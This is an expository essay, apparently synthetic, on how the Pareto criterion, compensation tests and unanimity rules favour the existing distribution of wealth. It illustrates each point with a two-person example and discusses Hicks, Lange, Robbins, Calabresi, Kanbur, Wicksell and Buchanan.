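# How the Pareto Criterion and Compensation Tests Favour the Existing Distribution

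## Pareto improvements, compensation and starting points

Welfare economics judges economic arrangements, and changes to them, by how well people fare under them. Much of it rests on an idea of the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923): a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off is a gain for the group. This judgment doesn't require deciding whose welfare matters more. Few real policies meet that standard, so economists also developed compensation tests, which depend on whether the people who gain from a change could fully compensate those who lose. Both standards measure gains and losses from a starting point at which people have very unequal holdings.

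### A two-person example

In a simple example, two people, A and B, divide 100 units of a good that each wants more of. A holds 90 and B holds 10, written (90, 10), and neither cares how much the other has. A possible reform, such as removing a trade barrier, would raise the total to 120 but would not determine how A and B divide it.

The *baseline* is the state from which we measure gains and losses. It can be the actual state, here (90, 10), or a hypothetical one, such as what would happen next year without the reform. A person's *endowment* is what they hold at the baseline, including money, goods and legal rights, such as a landlord's right to collect rent.

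A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one person better off, and no one worse off, than at the baseline. Let uᵢ(x) stand for the welfare (economists say "utility") of person i in state x. A move from baseline x to state y is then a Pareto improvement if

uᵢ(y) ≥ uᵢ(x) for every person i, and uⱼ(y) > uⱼ(x) for at least one person j.

A state is *Pareto efficient* if no feasible state is a Pareto improvement over it, where a feasible state is one that resources and technology allow. Earlier writers call such a state an optimum, which suggests more than the definition contains. *Welfare Economics* (1987), in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, gives a slightly looser definition, under which a state is optimal if no feasible alternative makes *everyone* better off. The two definitions agree in the example, because whenever A could gain without B losing, they could share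 the gain so that both are better off.

If A and B have 100 units to divide, (90, 10) is efficient because B can get more only if A gets less. The divisions (50, 50) and (100, 0) are efficient for the same reason. A division is inefficient only if it leaves some units unused, as (60, 30) does with ten.

*The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (1942), by the Polish economist Oskar Lange, shows what efficiency leaves open. Lange treated a community's total welfare as a vector listing everyone's utilities, whereas earlier writers had used a sum. One vector is greater than another when at least one of its entries is greater and none is smaller. Many pairs, such as (90, 10) and (50, 50), cannot be ranked this way. To find a maximum, Lange fixed the utility of everyone except one person and raised that person's utility as far as technology permits. If A's utility is fixed at 90 units, B can have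 at most 10; if A's is fixed at 50, B can have at most 50. Both results are maxima. Lange remarked that the level at which one fixes the rich man's utility is arbitrary, and that in an economy with prices this amounts to leaving the distribution of incomes arbitrary.

### Efficient states and improving changes

People often conflate efficiency with improvement, which causes a good deal of confusion about the status quo. Efficiency is a property of a state. Whether (50, 50) is efficient depends on what is feasible and what A and B want, not on who held what in the past. Improvement is a relation between a state and a baseline, so whether (50, 50) is an improvement can depend on which baseline it is compared with.

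The reform shows that an efficient allocation is not always a Pareto improvement on the existing one. Once a total of 120 is feasible, (60, 60) is efficient, while (90, 10) and (50, 50) no longer are. Moving to (60, 60) is a Pareto improvement if the baseline is (50, 50), but not if it is (90, 10), because A then loses 30. An allocation can also be a Pareto improvement without being efficient. For example, (95, 15) improves on (90, 10) but leaves ten of the 120 units unused. Anyone who objects to (60, 60) therefore cannot do so on grounds of efficiency and has to object that A ends up with less than A has now.

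In a footnote to *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, the British economist John Hicks (1939) observed that an economy has an indefinite number of optima, which differ in how they distribute wealth. From a given inefficient starting point, a society can reach some of them without making anyone worse off. The others would leave some people worse off than they were at first, but Hicks insisted that these "are optimum positions all the same". A society could reach them without harming anyone if it began from a different starting point.

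The Pareto principle, that every Pareto improvement is a gain, is fairly modest. It gives a sufficient condition for calling a change good, so many other changes may be good as well. The *no-loser rule* is much stronger because it permits a change *only* if the change is a Pareto improvement over the baseline. In Lange's terms, the rule sets a minimum for the quantities that the definition of efficiency left arbitrary. It forbids A from falling below 90 because A already has 90. The existing distribution therefore matters because of the rule, since the definition of efficiency doesn't refer to it.

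### Why economists stopped comparing people

Earlier economists were less cautious. According to *The Paretian System*, a history of the subject on the HET Website, the dominant view from Jeremy Bentham onwards was that the best policy yields the greatest sum of happiness. Combined with the assumption that an extra pound means less to a rich person than to a poor one, this view readily supports redistribution. A. C. Pigou and his colleagues at Cambridge reasoned this way into the 1930s, assuming that people have roughly equal capacities for satisfaction.

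That supposition is an *interpersonal comparison of welfare*, a judgment that compares one person's level of welfare, or their gain or loss, with another's. In 1932 Lionel Robbins, of the London School of Economics, argued that such comparisons have no scientific standing. A's choices can show what A prefers, and B's choices can show what B prefers, but neither person's choices show whose satisfaction is greater. Adding their satisfactions together therefore requires a value judgment, which Robbins considered outside the science of economics.

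An example shows what worried him. Suppose the reform moves the division from (90, 10) to (60, 60). If one unit of the good gives each person one unit of utility, A loses 30, B gains 50, and the sum rises by 20. If we double the numbers on A's scale, A loses 60 and the sum falls by 10. A would make the same choices on either scale, always taking more units over fewer, so A's behaviour cannot show which scale is right. On both scales A loses and B gains, so the move is not a Pareto improvement on either. Lange made the same point in general form, since his conditions for a maximum hold under any transformation of a person's utility that keeps the order of that person's preferences.

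In 1938 the Oxford economist Roy Harrod argued that if nobody may weigh one person's loss against another's gain, economists cannot recommend any policy, and the economist as adviser is "completely stultified". His test case was the repeal of the Corn Laws, the British tariffs on imported grain. Economists had long applauded the repeal, although landlords lost heavily from it. Robbins (1997), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, first published in 1938 as a comment on Harrod, described the practical implications of their differences as very slender. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* cites a 1981 clarification in which Robbins explained that he had never wanted to dismiss normative questions, only to make clear that comparisons of welfare, though useful and necessary, are among them.

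Younger economists took Robbins's ban on comparing people's welfare more seriously than he did. Hicks agreed with him about comparisons but feared that a purely descriptive economics would become "an excuse for the shirking of live issues". He wanted a theory of policy that both a socialist and a liberal could accept. Adding up welfare across people, he wrote, is like taking a temperature from many thermometers that work on different principles. The total depends on the weight given to each instrument, and equal weights are only one choice. A change that benefits some people and harms nobody avoids this problem because it counts as a gain under any positive weights. This real advantage made Pareto's criterion attractive in the 1930s.

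Lange's paper shows what economics loses when it avoids comparing utility between people. Lange assumed that the marginal utility of income follows the same curve for everybody and that the community attaches the same importance to each person. From these assumptions he derived equal incomes for all, though earnings in money could still differ because he counted leisure, safety and pleasant work as part of income. A single comparison of this kind would pick (50, 50) out of all the divisions of 100. Without it, economics provides no basis for choosing among them.

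Economists still disagree about how much Robbins's argument proves. Ian Little replied in 1950 that judging one person happier than another is an ordinary empirical judgment, which people make all the time. Ng's recent defence of such comparisons, *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, grants that the analysis of Pareto efficiency can do without them but argues that questions of equality and distribution need them. Even if we accept the ban on comparisons in full, and so cannot rank (90, 10) against (50, 50), the ban gives no reason to move from the first to the second or to stay at the first, so a preference for staying needs a separate argument.

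### The two theorems of welfare economics

The best-known results in the field are two theorems about markets. Their labels had become standard by about 1970, according to Blaug (2007), and the first theorem is usually credited to Pareto, in 1906.

By the first theorem, a competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient if all individuals and firms are selfish price takers. A price taker is too small to influence prices, and a competitive equilibrium is a set of prices at which supply equals demand in every market. The theorem fails where one person's activity affects another in ways that no price covers, as smoke from a factory does. The New Palgrave Dictionary has a short proof for an economy made up only of firms. Suppose that another production plan yielded more of one output, or used less of one input, all else equal. At the equilibrium prices, all of them positive, that plan would be worth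 more than the equilibrium plan. At least one firm could then have earned a higher profit, which contradicts the assumption that every firm was maximising profit.

The proof holds regardless of who owns the firms. A market reaches an efficient outcome whether A starts with nearly everything or holdings start out equal. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell made this point against Pareto, who in his view had confused efficiency with the social optimum. There are infinitely many efficient allocations, and competition leads to one of them, which need not be the best for society.

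The second theorem is the usual reply to this complaint. Given the right lump-sum taxes and transfers, competitive markets can reach almost any efficient state. A lump-sum payment stays the same whatever the payer does, so it gives nobody a reason to work or trade less. The theorem needs stronger assumptions than the first, roughly that people like mixtures of goods and that production has no economies of scale. In the HET Website's account, the planner redistributes endowments and then leaves allocation to the private market.

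The no-loser rule forbids the first of these steps whenever it matters. To get from (90, 10) to (50, 50), someone has to take 40 units from A. The same conflict arises with more than one good. Suppose the baseline is the outcome that the market would reach from existing endowments. By the first theorem, that outcome is efficient, so no feasible state is a Pareto improvement over it, and any transfer that changes anybody's welfare must leave at least one person worse off. If the baseline is instead set before anyone has traded, the rule allows a little more redistribution, since a transfer could shift some of the gains from trade between the parties. It still could not push A below the welfare that A's original holdings secure without any trade.

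The second welfare theorem relies on transfers that would leave some people worse off than they are today. Anyone who holds that no policy may do this therefore cannot use the theorem to answer complaints about unequal markets.

### The question

Almost every reform hurts someone, so the no-loser rule, applied strictly, would block most economic policy, including the repeal of the Corn Laws. Hicks and Nicholas Kaldor therefore proposed in 1939 that a change should pass if the winners *could* compensate the losers and still gain, whether or not they ever pay. Economists call tests of this kind compensation tests. They yield a result for far more policies than the Pareto criterion does, though Tibor Scitovsky soon pointed out that a change and its reversal can both pass such a test.

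Both the Pareto criterion and compensation tests depend on the starting distribution. If it is (90, 10), taking away any of A's 90 units counts as a loss to A, whereas if it is (50, 50), 40 of those units would be a gain. The starting distribution can also affect a compensation test less obviously, because what people can offer to pay depends on what they already hold. For each test, the question is exactly where the starting distribution affects the result and whether that influence needs a justification.

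## How a rule against making anyone worse off limits change

When the reform raises the total from 100 units to 120 and A and B start at (90, 10), the no-loser rule permits only divisions that give A at least 90 and B at least 10. This assumes that A and B still care only about their own holdings. If people also cared about their relative standing, the rule would permit fewer divisions, and Markey-Towler (2017) argues in *Economics cannot isolate itself from political theory* that it would permit nothing.

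### The states within reach

The *reachable set* contains every feasible state that the no-loser rule permits from a given baseline, including the baseline itself. Let a and b be the final holdings of A and B. The rule requires a ≥ 90 and b ≥ 10, and total resources limit a + b to at most 120. Plotted with a and b as the axes, the states that meet all three conditions form a small triangle with corners at (90, 10), (110, 10) and (90, 30). B does best at (90, 30), where B gets all 20 extra units but still has only a quarter of the total.

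Equal shares, (60, 60), lie outside the triangle, even though B would gain 50 units. The rule also forbids (89, 31), where A loses one unit and B's holding more than triples. It applies whatever the units are worth to each person, even if A would lose part of a second yacht and B would gain enough food to live on. Ravi Kanbur, a development economist at Cornell, gives an extreme case in *Pareto's Revenge* (2005). If someone takes a dollar from a billionaire and gives it to a pauper, nobody can declare society better off under Pareto's criterion. Kanbur recalls that this outraged him as a young man.

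The rule restricts change from any baseline, equal or unequal. The efficient divisions of 120 units run from (120, 0) to (0, 120). From a baseline of (90, 10), the rule permits only those that give B between 10 and 30 units, which is one sixth of the range. From (50, 50), it also permits one sixth of the range, but B gets between 50 and 70 units. The baseline distribution affects where the permitted range lies but not how wide it is. Its width equals the *surplus*, which is the 20 units that the reform adds to the baseline total.

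The ranges from (90, 10) and (50, 50) don't overlap, so two societies with the same resources, technology and tastes could never reach the same division of the 120 units if one started from each baseline and both kept to the rule. Their ranges overlap only if B's starting holdings in the two societies differ by no more than the surplus.

### How much growth equality requires

If the total grows enough, A and B can reach equal shares without A losing anything. To find out how much growth this takes in general, suppose that n people divide a total, that the average holding is m and that the richest person holds M. If growth multiplies the total by g, equal division gives everyone gm. Nobody loses as long as gm is at least as large as every baseline holding, which is true exactly when it is at least as large as the biggest one. Equal division therefore becomes permissible only when

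g ≥ M / m.

In the example, M is 90 and m is 50, so the total must grow by a factor of 1.8, to 180. The division is then (90, 90), with B receiving all 80 additional units.

Partial moves towards equality need less growth. If person i's share of the total would change from sᵢ to tᵢ, the rule requires g·tᵢ ≥ sᵢ for everyone, so the growth factor g must be at least the largest ratio sᵢ/tᵢ. Starting from (90, 10), this gives the following minimum totals.

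| B's share of the new total | Smallest total that permits it | Resulting division |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 120 | (90, 30) |
| One third | 135 | (90, 45) |
| Two fifths | 150 | (90, 60) |
| One half | 180 | (90, 90) |

In every row, A receives none of the growth. If A and B instead split it equally, A stays 80 units ahead of B, and at a total of 180 they hold 130 and 50. If they split it in proportion to what they already have, B's share stays at one tenth. The rule permits all of these divisions, so the choice among them depends on bargaining or some other principle.

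The threshold for equality depends on the single largest holding, so it can be very high in a large society. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year grows by a factor of 1.8 in about 20 years. If the richest person holds ten thousand times the average, an economy growing at the same rate takes more than 300 years to reach the threshold, and that person would have to gain nothing during that time.

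Ordinary growth doesn't bring equal division closer if the baseline is a hypothetical future that already includes that growth. Suppose that without any policy change A's and B's holdings would double over the coming decades, to (180, 20). If that future is the baseline, a policy must leave A with at least 180, so equal division requires a total of at least 360. The policy itself would have to produce the additional 160.

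### The ratchet

The rule permits A to take the whole surplus, since (110, 10) leaves B no worse off. If (110, 10) then becomes the baseline and the feasible total is still 120, the rule allows no further change. B could have had up to 30 units before this step but can now have no more than 10.

This happens because "at least as good for everyone" is a transitive relation. Suppose that nobody is worse off in y than in x, and nobody is worse off in z than in y. Then nobody is worse off in z than in x. Every state that people can reach from y was therefore already within reach from x, or in symbols

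R(y) ⊆ R(x),

where R(x) is the reachable set from baseline x. When y is a Pareto improvement on x, the set also loses at least one member, because people cannot go back to x. So as long as the set of feasible states stays fixed, each permitted step makes the reachable set smaller, and a long series of steps never leads anywhere that a single step could not have reached.

Growth adds new states, but people then count gains and losses from the higher baseline. If a later discovery raises the total to 140, B can reach at most 30 units from (110, 10), compared with 50 from (90, 10). The total needed for equal shares without making A worse off has also risen, from 180 to 220. Markey-Towler proves that one person can grow richer without limit while everyone else stays the same, with every step a Pareto improvement. If the first state is efficient and each step depends on the discovery of a new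 good, then every later state is also efficient until the next discovery.

The rule can also protect B's gains. If B takes the surplus and (90, 30) becomes the baseline, A can't take those 20 units back. From (90, 10), the rule also prevents A from pushing B down to 5. It protects everyone's holdings, so it protects more for A, who has more. To bring B closer to A, most of the growth would have to go to B at each step, which the rule doesn't require.

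One way to stop the ratchet is to keep the original baseline permanently. If the baseline remained (90, 10), the society could still move from (110, 10) to (90, 30), because A would lose 20 units but end up no worse off than at the start. But anyone who compares each new policy with the current situation resets the baseline every time, and so introduces the ratchet without deciding to.

### Silence and prohibition

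The Pareto criterion cannot rank (90, 10) against (60, 60), whichever of the two a society starts from. It favours the status quo only if someone adds a rule to stay put whenever the criterion gives no ranking. Under that rule, a society at either distribution stays there.

The lack of a ranking doesn't mean that the two states are equally good. If it did, (90, 10) would be as good as (60, 60), and (60, 60) would be as good as (95, 15), since the criterion doesn't rank that pair either. Then (90, 10) would be as good as (95, 15), but the criterion ranks (95, 15) higher. (90, 10) and (60, 60) remain unranked until someone brings in another principle.

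The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the Pareto principle generally neither supports nor opposes public policies. If every policy the principle doesn't support were forbidden, most policies would be ruled out. Repealing most of them once they were in force would also be ruled out, because repeal would hurt the people who had come to benefit.

The word "optimum" makes it easy to overlook that a Pareto-optimal state can be a bad one. In *The most misleading definition in economics*, a draft chapter for a book on opportunity cost, John Q (2015) applies that description to Pareto optimality. Kanbur recalls bristling at a 1959 paper by his Cambridge tutor, M. J. Farrell, who called the concept of a Pareto optimum "completely objective". He preferred a remark he heard the economist Amartya Sen make in a seminar: "A society can be Pareto Optimal and still be perfectly disgusting." If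 B is starving at (110, 10), and any food for B would have to come from A, the state is still Pareto optimal. This means that feeding B would make A worse off, which is no reason to withhold the food.

It is possible to accept all of Pareto's rankings without giving any baseline a special status. A *social welfare function* assigns a number to each state according to how well everyone fares in it. One that Kanbur uses as an illustration adds up the logarithms of people's incomes:

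W = log a + log b.

Since a logarithm always rises with income, any Pareto improvement raises W. W also ranks the pairs of states that Pareto's criterion cannot. Adding the logarithms of incomes puts states in the same order as multiplying the incomes, so we can score (90, 10) as 900, (95, 15) as 1,425, (90, 30) as 2,700 and (60, 60) as 3,600. These scores do not depend on where the society started. At (90, 10), an extra unit adds about nine times as much to W if it goes to B rather than A, because W weights small gains by the inverse of the recipient's income.

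By this measure an inefficient state can be better than an efficient one. Once 120 units are feasible, (50, 50) leaves 20 unused, but it scores 2,500 while the efficient (110, 10) scores 1,100. Someone who doesn't share this concern for equality could add up the units instead. The sum ranks (60, 60), (90, 30) and (110, 10) equally, and all three above (90, 10). It also agrees with every Pareto ranking and needs no baseline. Both functions require a comparison between A and B, which Robbins regarded as a value judgment, and people will disagree about which function to use.

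But the no-loser rule is not neutral either. Even someone who counted each unit A loses as heavily as a thousand units B gains would approve a change in which A lost one unit and B gained two thousand. The rule forbids that change. As a judgment about welfare, it therefore gives A's losses absolute priority over B's gains, and economists who refuse to compare people's welfare have no basis for that priority. A defender can try to justify the rule on other grounds, such as consent, as those who favour unanimous voting do.

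Economists can also use Pareto's criterion to judge policies without forbidding losses. Coate (1999), in *An Efficiency Approach to the Evaluation of Policy Changes*, proposed comparing a policy with the other changes a government could make from the status quo, instead of the usual comparison of people's welfare before and after the policy. In the example, a move from (90, 10) to (60, 50) looks bad under this approach because (65, 55) is also feasible and both people prefer it. A move to (60, 60) does not look bad, even though A loses 30 units, because no other feasible change would be better for both people.

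### Calabresi's argument that every state is already efficient

The example has so far assumed that the 20 extra units are available. Guido Calabresi, then dean of Yale Law School, argued in *The Pointlessness of Pareto* (1991) that such opportunities don't exist, because any society is always at a Pareto efficient point or will get there immediately.

He built on the work of the economist Ronald Coase. In 1937, Coase explained that firms exist because organising people in a hierarchy sometimes costs less than making deals in a market. Economists call the costs of finding partners, negotiating and enforcing agreements *transaction costs*. In 1960, Coase argued that without these costs, people would bargain their way to an efficient outcome from any starting point. Many readers concluded that transaction costs keep society from reaching efficient states, and that good policy should remove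 these costs.

Calabresi replied that transaction costs are like any other cost. An engine wastes energy through friction, but nobody takes this to show that everyone could be better off today, because nobody has a frictionless engine. Similarly, if A and B could gain 20 units from a deal that would cost 25 units to negotiate, the gain isn't feasible.

If a change would hurt nobody, and everyone knows about it and can carry it out, it will already have happened, because nobody has a reason to object. So no such improvements are left to adopt, and every proposal either harms somebody or tries to make new outcomes possible through new knowledge, technology or organisation. Calabresi applied the same reasoning to laws that would make bargaining easier, which would have passed long ago if nobody stood to lose from them.

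Innovation usually makes some people worse off as well. The steam engine caused many kinds of accidents, and even manna from heaven would hurt farmers who had crops to sell. Research also costs money, which comes from taxpayers if the government funds it. If Calabresi is right, the reachable set from any actual state contains only that state until somebody discovers something new, so a government following the no-loser rule could do almost nothing.

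How much this proves depends on what we count as a cost. Calabresi treats even delay as a transaction cost. Suppose that A and B hear on Monday about a reform that would give them 100 and 20 units, and they adopt it on Friday. By his reckoning, the existing distribution of (90, 10) was efficient until Friday. Under this definition, no evidence could show that a society had missed an opportunity, because whatever held it back counts as a limit on what was feasible. The practical question is still whether A and B can get from (90, 10) to (100, 20) without harming anyone. Calabresi could agree that they can, but he would say the move expands what is feasible, while other economists would say it removes an inefficiency.

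A similar difficulty affects what Calabresi counts as a loss. He counts someone as losing if they believe, "rightly or wrongly", that they will lose, whereas our definition of a Pareto improvement depends on how people actually fare. If B opposes the reform because B wrongly expects to end up with 5 units, the reform is still a Pareto improvement that nobody has made. The same is true if B refuses (100, 20) in the hope of getting (90, 30). Calabresi classes accepting (100, 20) as a loss because B would give up a bargaining chip, although B would have twice as many units as before. He grants that discoveries, chance and even compulsion can turn out to leave everyone better off. His result is therefore about what people would agree to in advance, and it doesn't rule out changes that would in fact harm no one.

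He also counts people as worse off if they envy the winners or disapprove of the outcome. He accepts that his conclusion would not follow if only financial losses counted, because people might block a change that cost them no money. In a model where A and B care only about their own holdings, neither objects out of envy or disapproval, but ignorance, bargaining tactics and the cost of making a deal can still prevent a change.

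Calabresi's argument is still a useful challenge to claims that a reform would harm nobody. Asking why the reform has not already happened will often reveal a loser or a cost that the proposal left out.

Calabresi's argument doesn't favour the existing distribution either. If every actual state is efficient given its costs, then (50, 50) would also have been efficient had history led there. The efficiency of (90, 10) is therefore no reason to prefer it, and Calabresi concluded that both criticising and supporting the status quo require judgments about distribution. In a footnote he added that a requirement to compensate the losers from innovation might have "a conservative bias", because it could block changes that greatly benefit deserving people but slightly harm others.

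### How rarely real policies lack losers

Kanbur reached a similar view of the no-loser rule through practical policy work. He writes that almost no policy makes "nobody, nobody at all, worse off". The losers are not always rich. When a government restructures an economy, some poor people lose jobs in protected industries or state-owned enterprises, while others find work in exporting firms.

A government could in principle pay the losers out of the gains, but it may be unable to identify them. *Pigou Creates Losers*, a paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, derives a condition that an efficient policy must meet to leave no losers. The condition relates the size of the policy's gains to how well the government can predict each person's burden from the facts it uses to set payments. Suppose a reform costs ten people 5 units each and gives ninety others 1 unit each, for a net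 gain of 40. If the government can identify the ten, the others can pay them 50 units in total and still keep 40. If it can't tell anyone apart, it has to tax everyone equally and pay everyone equally, so the tax and the payment cancel out and the ten still lose.

Even when the government knows who has lost, paying them uses up part of the gain. Saint-Paul points out in *Pareto-Improving Structural Reforms* that compensating losers may be politically necessary, but the taxes that pay for it distort people's choices. Suppose that the reform to 120 units would initially produce (70, 50), so that B owes A 20 units. If a quarter of whatever B pays is lost in the transfer, B has to give up almost 27 units and keeps about 23. If more than half is lost, compensating A would leave B with less than the original 10, so the reform can't satisfy the no-loser rule even though it adds 20 units to the total.

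Some reforms may come close to making no one worse off. In a planned economy, the state can keep its existing quotas and fixed prices while letting people trade anything beyond the quotas at market prices. Lau, Qian and Roland (1997), in *Pareto-Improving Economic Reforms through Dual-Track Liberalization*, presented this method as a way to reform without losers, though Che and Facchini (2004), in *Dual Track Liberalization*, also consider cases with losers. The method protects people by preserving what the plan already entitled them to. A factory that was receiving cheap steel keeps receiving it, whether or not it had a good claim to it.

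Kanbur eventually moved some way back towards the Pareto criterion. He became uncomfortable with how welfare functions let one poor person's gain cancel out another's loss. He imagines two equally poor people and a reform that gives one of them 100 units and takes 30 from the other, a net gain of 70. The government could redesign the reform so that each person gains 30, though this would use up 10 units. Kanbur prefers the redesigned version even though it reduces total poverty by less. A function that gives more weight to the poorest can also favour the redesign, but he objects to the cancelling itself and says he can construct a similar example for any set of weights. He also expects losers to resist, which uses up resources and can stop a reform.

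Kanbur's remedy is to combine reforms with compensation, and ideally to have a permanent system that lifts everyone to a social minimum at the expense of those above it. The strict no-loser rule might well forbid a government to set up such a system, because people above the minimum would lose. Kanbur accepts their losses and still favours taking from the rich to give to the poor, as long as the rich can't block it. If A is rich and B is poor, he would therefore support a move from (90, 10) to (60, 60) unless A could stop it.

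## Unanimity and the case for starting from the status quo

A government could apply the no-loser rule by estimating everyone's welfare, or it could ask people to vote. If a change needs everyone's consent, each person can veto any departure from the baseline. A will presumably reject any division that leaves A with fewer than 90 units, and B will reject any that leaves B with fewer than 10. The American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock (1962) drew this connection explicitly in *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*. If economists judge whether people are better off only by what those people choose, they can show that a change harms nobody only by getting everybody to agree to it.

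The vote and the rule can still give different results. B might veto a Pareto improvement to hold out for a better one. A might vote for (60, 60) out of a sense of fairness, giving up 30 units. A's veto protects A's control over the 90 units, which includes the choice to give some away.

### Wicksell's rule for taxes

Knut Wicksell, Pareto's Swedish critic, brought the idea of governing by unanimous consent into economics. In *A New Principle of Just Taxation*, an essay first published in 1896, Wicksell (1958) proposed that parliament vote on each item of public spending together with the taxes to fund it, and adopt the package only if approval was nearly unanimous. He thought it a "blatant injustice" to make people pay for activities that did nothing for them or even worked against their interests.

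Voting on the spending and the taxes together makes agreement much easier. Suppose a road costs 20 units and is worth 24 to A and 6 to B. If each pays 10, B loses 4 and votes against it. If A pays 16 and B pays 4, A gains 8, B gains 2, and both vote for it. Whenever a project is worth more in total than it costs, some division of the cost benefits everyone, and Wicksell expected a parliament to be able to find one, at least approximately. If the road is worth only 18 in total, every division leaves A or B worse off, and parliament rejects it. Letting a proposal pass despite a few votes against it makes it harder for a single member to hold out for a better deal, but the dissenters may then have to pay for something they don't want.

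A tax that takes 40 units from A and gives them to B can't pass this way, because A gets nothing in return. Wicksell recognised that justice in taxation "tacitly presupposes justice in the existing distribution of property and income". If A stole 30 of the 90 units from B, dividing the cost of the road according to benefit does not make the outcome just, and B can't recover the 30 units by vote because A would block it. So a society that wants Wicksell's rule to produce just taxes has to settle the justice of property by some other procedure.

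His rule protected existing property but not existing public spending. Douglas Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, points out that it required unanimity to continue spending as well as to increase it. The baseline is therefore a state in which people keep their property and the government spends nothing. If 4 of B's 10 units came from a public pension, A could end the pension by refusing to renew it, but B would have no similar way to end A's ownership of land.

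Johnson (2010), in *Wicksell's Social Philosophy and his Unanimity Rule*, argues that Wicksell intended the rule as a practical means to social justice, so it would be wrong to conclude that he wanted to shield the rich. A veto lets B refuse to help pay for a palace that only A will enjoy. *Wicksell and the Scandinavian and public choice traditions* describes how Swedish welfare economists and American free-market economists both came to claim him as a forefather. Each group can find support in his essay, depending on how seriously it takes the remark about property.

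### Choosing a voting rule

Buchanan and Tullock extended Wicksell's reasoning from taxes to collective decisions in general. Economists had long studied the costs that private actions impose on bystanders, such as smoke from a factory. Buchanan and Tullock noticed that a majority imposes costs on a minority in much the same way, since outvoted people must go along with the decision and cannot claim compensation. Under any rule short of unanimity, each person risks being outvoted. Only unanimity reduces the expected cost of other people's decisions to zero, so they argued that a rational person would always support a unanimity rule if reaching agreement cost nothing.

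Reaching agreement takes time and effort, and the burden grows quickly as more people have to agree. A person choosing a constitution therefore has to weigh the risk of being outvoted against the burden of bargaining. Suppose B expects 100 votes over a lifetime. Under majority rule, B expects to win 60, gaining 3 units each time, and lose 40, losing 2 units each time, for a net gain of 100. Under unanimity, B would gain 2 units from every decision but lose 1.5 to negotiation, for a net gain of 50. B prefers majority rule, and can work this out without comparing B's welfare with A's. If everyone's calculation favours majority rule, they will agree unanimously to make decisions without unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock accordingly call majority rule one of several "practical expedients".

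This argument works best when people don't know which side they will be on, and Buchanan and Tullock assume that each person expects to take different positions more or less at random. But someone who holds 90 of the 100 units can predict their position in nearly every vote on taxing wealth. Buchanan and Tullock concede in a footnote that sharp differences between people could prevent unanimous agreement even on the constitution. A and B might well agree on a rule for deciding where roads go but never on a rule for deciding about property.

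The economist Murray Rothbard, a far more radical opponent of government than Buchanan, complained in a review quoted in the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* that the division between constitutional choices and everyday policy put "a stamp of approval" on whatever governments already did. Rothbard was worried about existing taxes, whereas critics on the left worry about existing fortunes. If the status quo is (60, 60) after decades of taxation, a veto protects B's 60 units as firmly as it would have protected A's 90.

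### "We start from here"

Buchanan (1975), in *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty*, makes the status quo the starting point for reform. He accepts that nobody alive agreed to the present distribution of rights and that much of it may go back to force or fraud. But he argues that the status quo is unique simply because it exists. Any proposal has to get from the present arrangement to another one, and "we start from here". He denies that this defends the present arrangement, and remarks that almost everyone would privately prefer some alternative.

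Buchanan also asks who would impose a better distribution, and what gives that person the right to do so. In his view, an economist's belief that (60, 60) is better than (90, 10) is an opinion with no more authority than A's. He thinks the economist should instead present the reform as a hypothesis that everyone could gain from it. If A and B both agree to the reform, perhaps after some compensation, their agreement supports the hypothesis. If they can't agree on any version, the economist has no further standing to press for it.

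A contribution to Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013) explains that the requirement to compensate applies even when the status quo is biased towards one group. Suppose that 20 of A's 90 units come from an exclusive trading licence, and that abolishing it would produce (70, 45). The total rises from 100 to 115, but B must pay A 20 units for the loss of the licence, however A obtained it, which leaves them at (90, 25).

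Buchanan also argued that a right which others can change without the holder's agreement is not a basic right. If an outside power can take five of a person's ten units whenever it likes, that person owns those five only nominally. This argument depends partly on how "ownership" is defined, since most owners hold their property subject to taxes that a legislature can raise, and they still have something worth calling ownership.

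### Why holders might accept a loss

Buchanan thought that A could agree to a reduction in his holdings even under a unanimity rule, because people compare an offer with what they expect to happen if they refuse it. He imagined two people who begin without any law and spend much of their effort on stealing and on guarding what they have. They then agree to disarm, and each gains five units. Years later, their relative strength appears to have changed.

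| Situation | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Original state without law | 10 | 2 |
| Agreement to disarm | 15 | 7 |
| State without law, as A now imagines it | 6 | 6 |
| Revised agreement | 13 | 9 |

If the agreement collapsed, A would now lose nine units and B only one, so A has good reason to fear that B will stop respecting it. Giving up two units to make the rest more secure may be a good bargain for A. If they instead fell back to (6, 6) and disarmed again, with the same gain of five units each, they would end at (11, 11), so A still does better by conceding early.

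The move from (15, 7) to (13, 9) makes A worse off, so the no-loser rule forbids it. It counts as an improvement only when compared with the future A expects. Buchanan's account therefore makes the terms of agreement depend on what each side could get if cooperation failed, including what it could take by force. The philosopher David Gauthier later objected that the results of predation should not set the terms of a fair bargain.

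A also has to believe the threat. In a version of the example with three people, the state enforces the agreement, and A concedes nothing as long as A trusts the state to keep enforcing it. Buchanan expected this trust to weaken over time, because people who inherit rules feel less bound by them than those who agreed to them, so more people break the rules and enforcement becomes more expensive. He predicted that owners of inherited land or capital would be more willing to compromise than people with valuable general abilities, since people keep their abilities when order breaks down but may lose their property. He suspected that some wealthy heirs who call for reform in the name of justice may be trying to protect what they can of their wealth.

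None of this guarantees reform. Buchanan acknowledges that a favoured group in control of the government may think itself invulnerable and refuse to give up anything. A sufficiently determined government can maintain "almost any set of rights", though he thought a democratic one would find it increasingly difficult. A group that is wrong about being invulnerable may face revolution, but if it is right, B continues to hold 7 units. The account can explain why some elites make concessions, but it offers nothing to people who are too weak to threaten anyone.

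Nearly thirty years later, Buchanan (2004), in *The Status of the Status Quo*, returned to how a status quo should be defined, how it emerges and what value it has. He argued for starting from existing positions because the resulting changes are more likely to be voluntary, and so more likely to benefit everyone. Vanberg (2004), in *The Status Quo in Contractarian-Constitutionalist Perspective*, called favouritism towards the status quo one of the most common and persistent objections to Buchanan's approach. *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo* takes the objection seriously and divides it into two parts. Unanimity treats alternatives unequally, because one vote is enough to keep the status quo but every vote is needed to replace it. It also treats people unequally, because those who like the status quo can impose it on everyone else.

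### Harm from doing nothing

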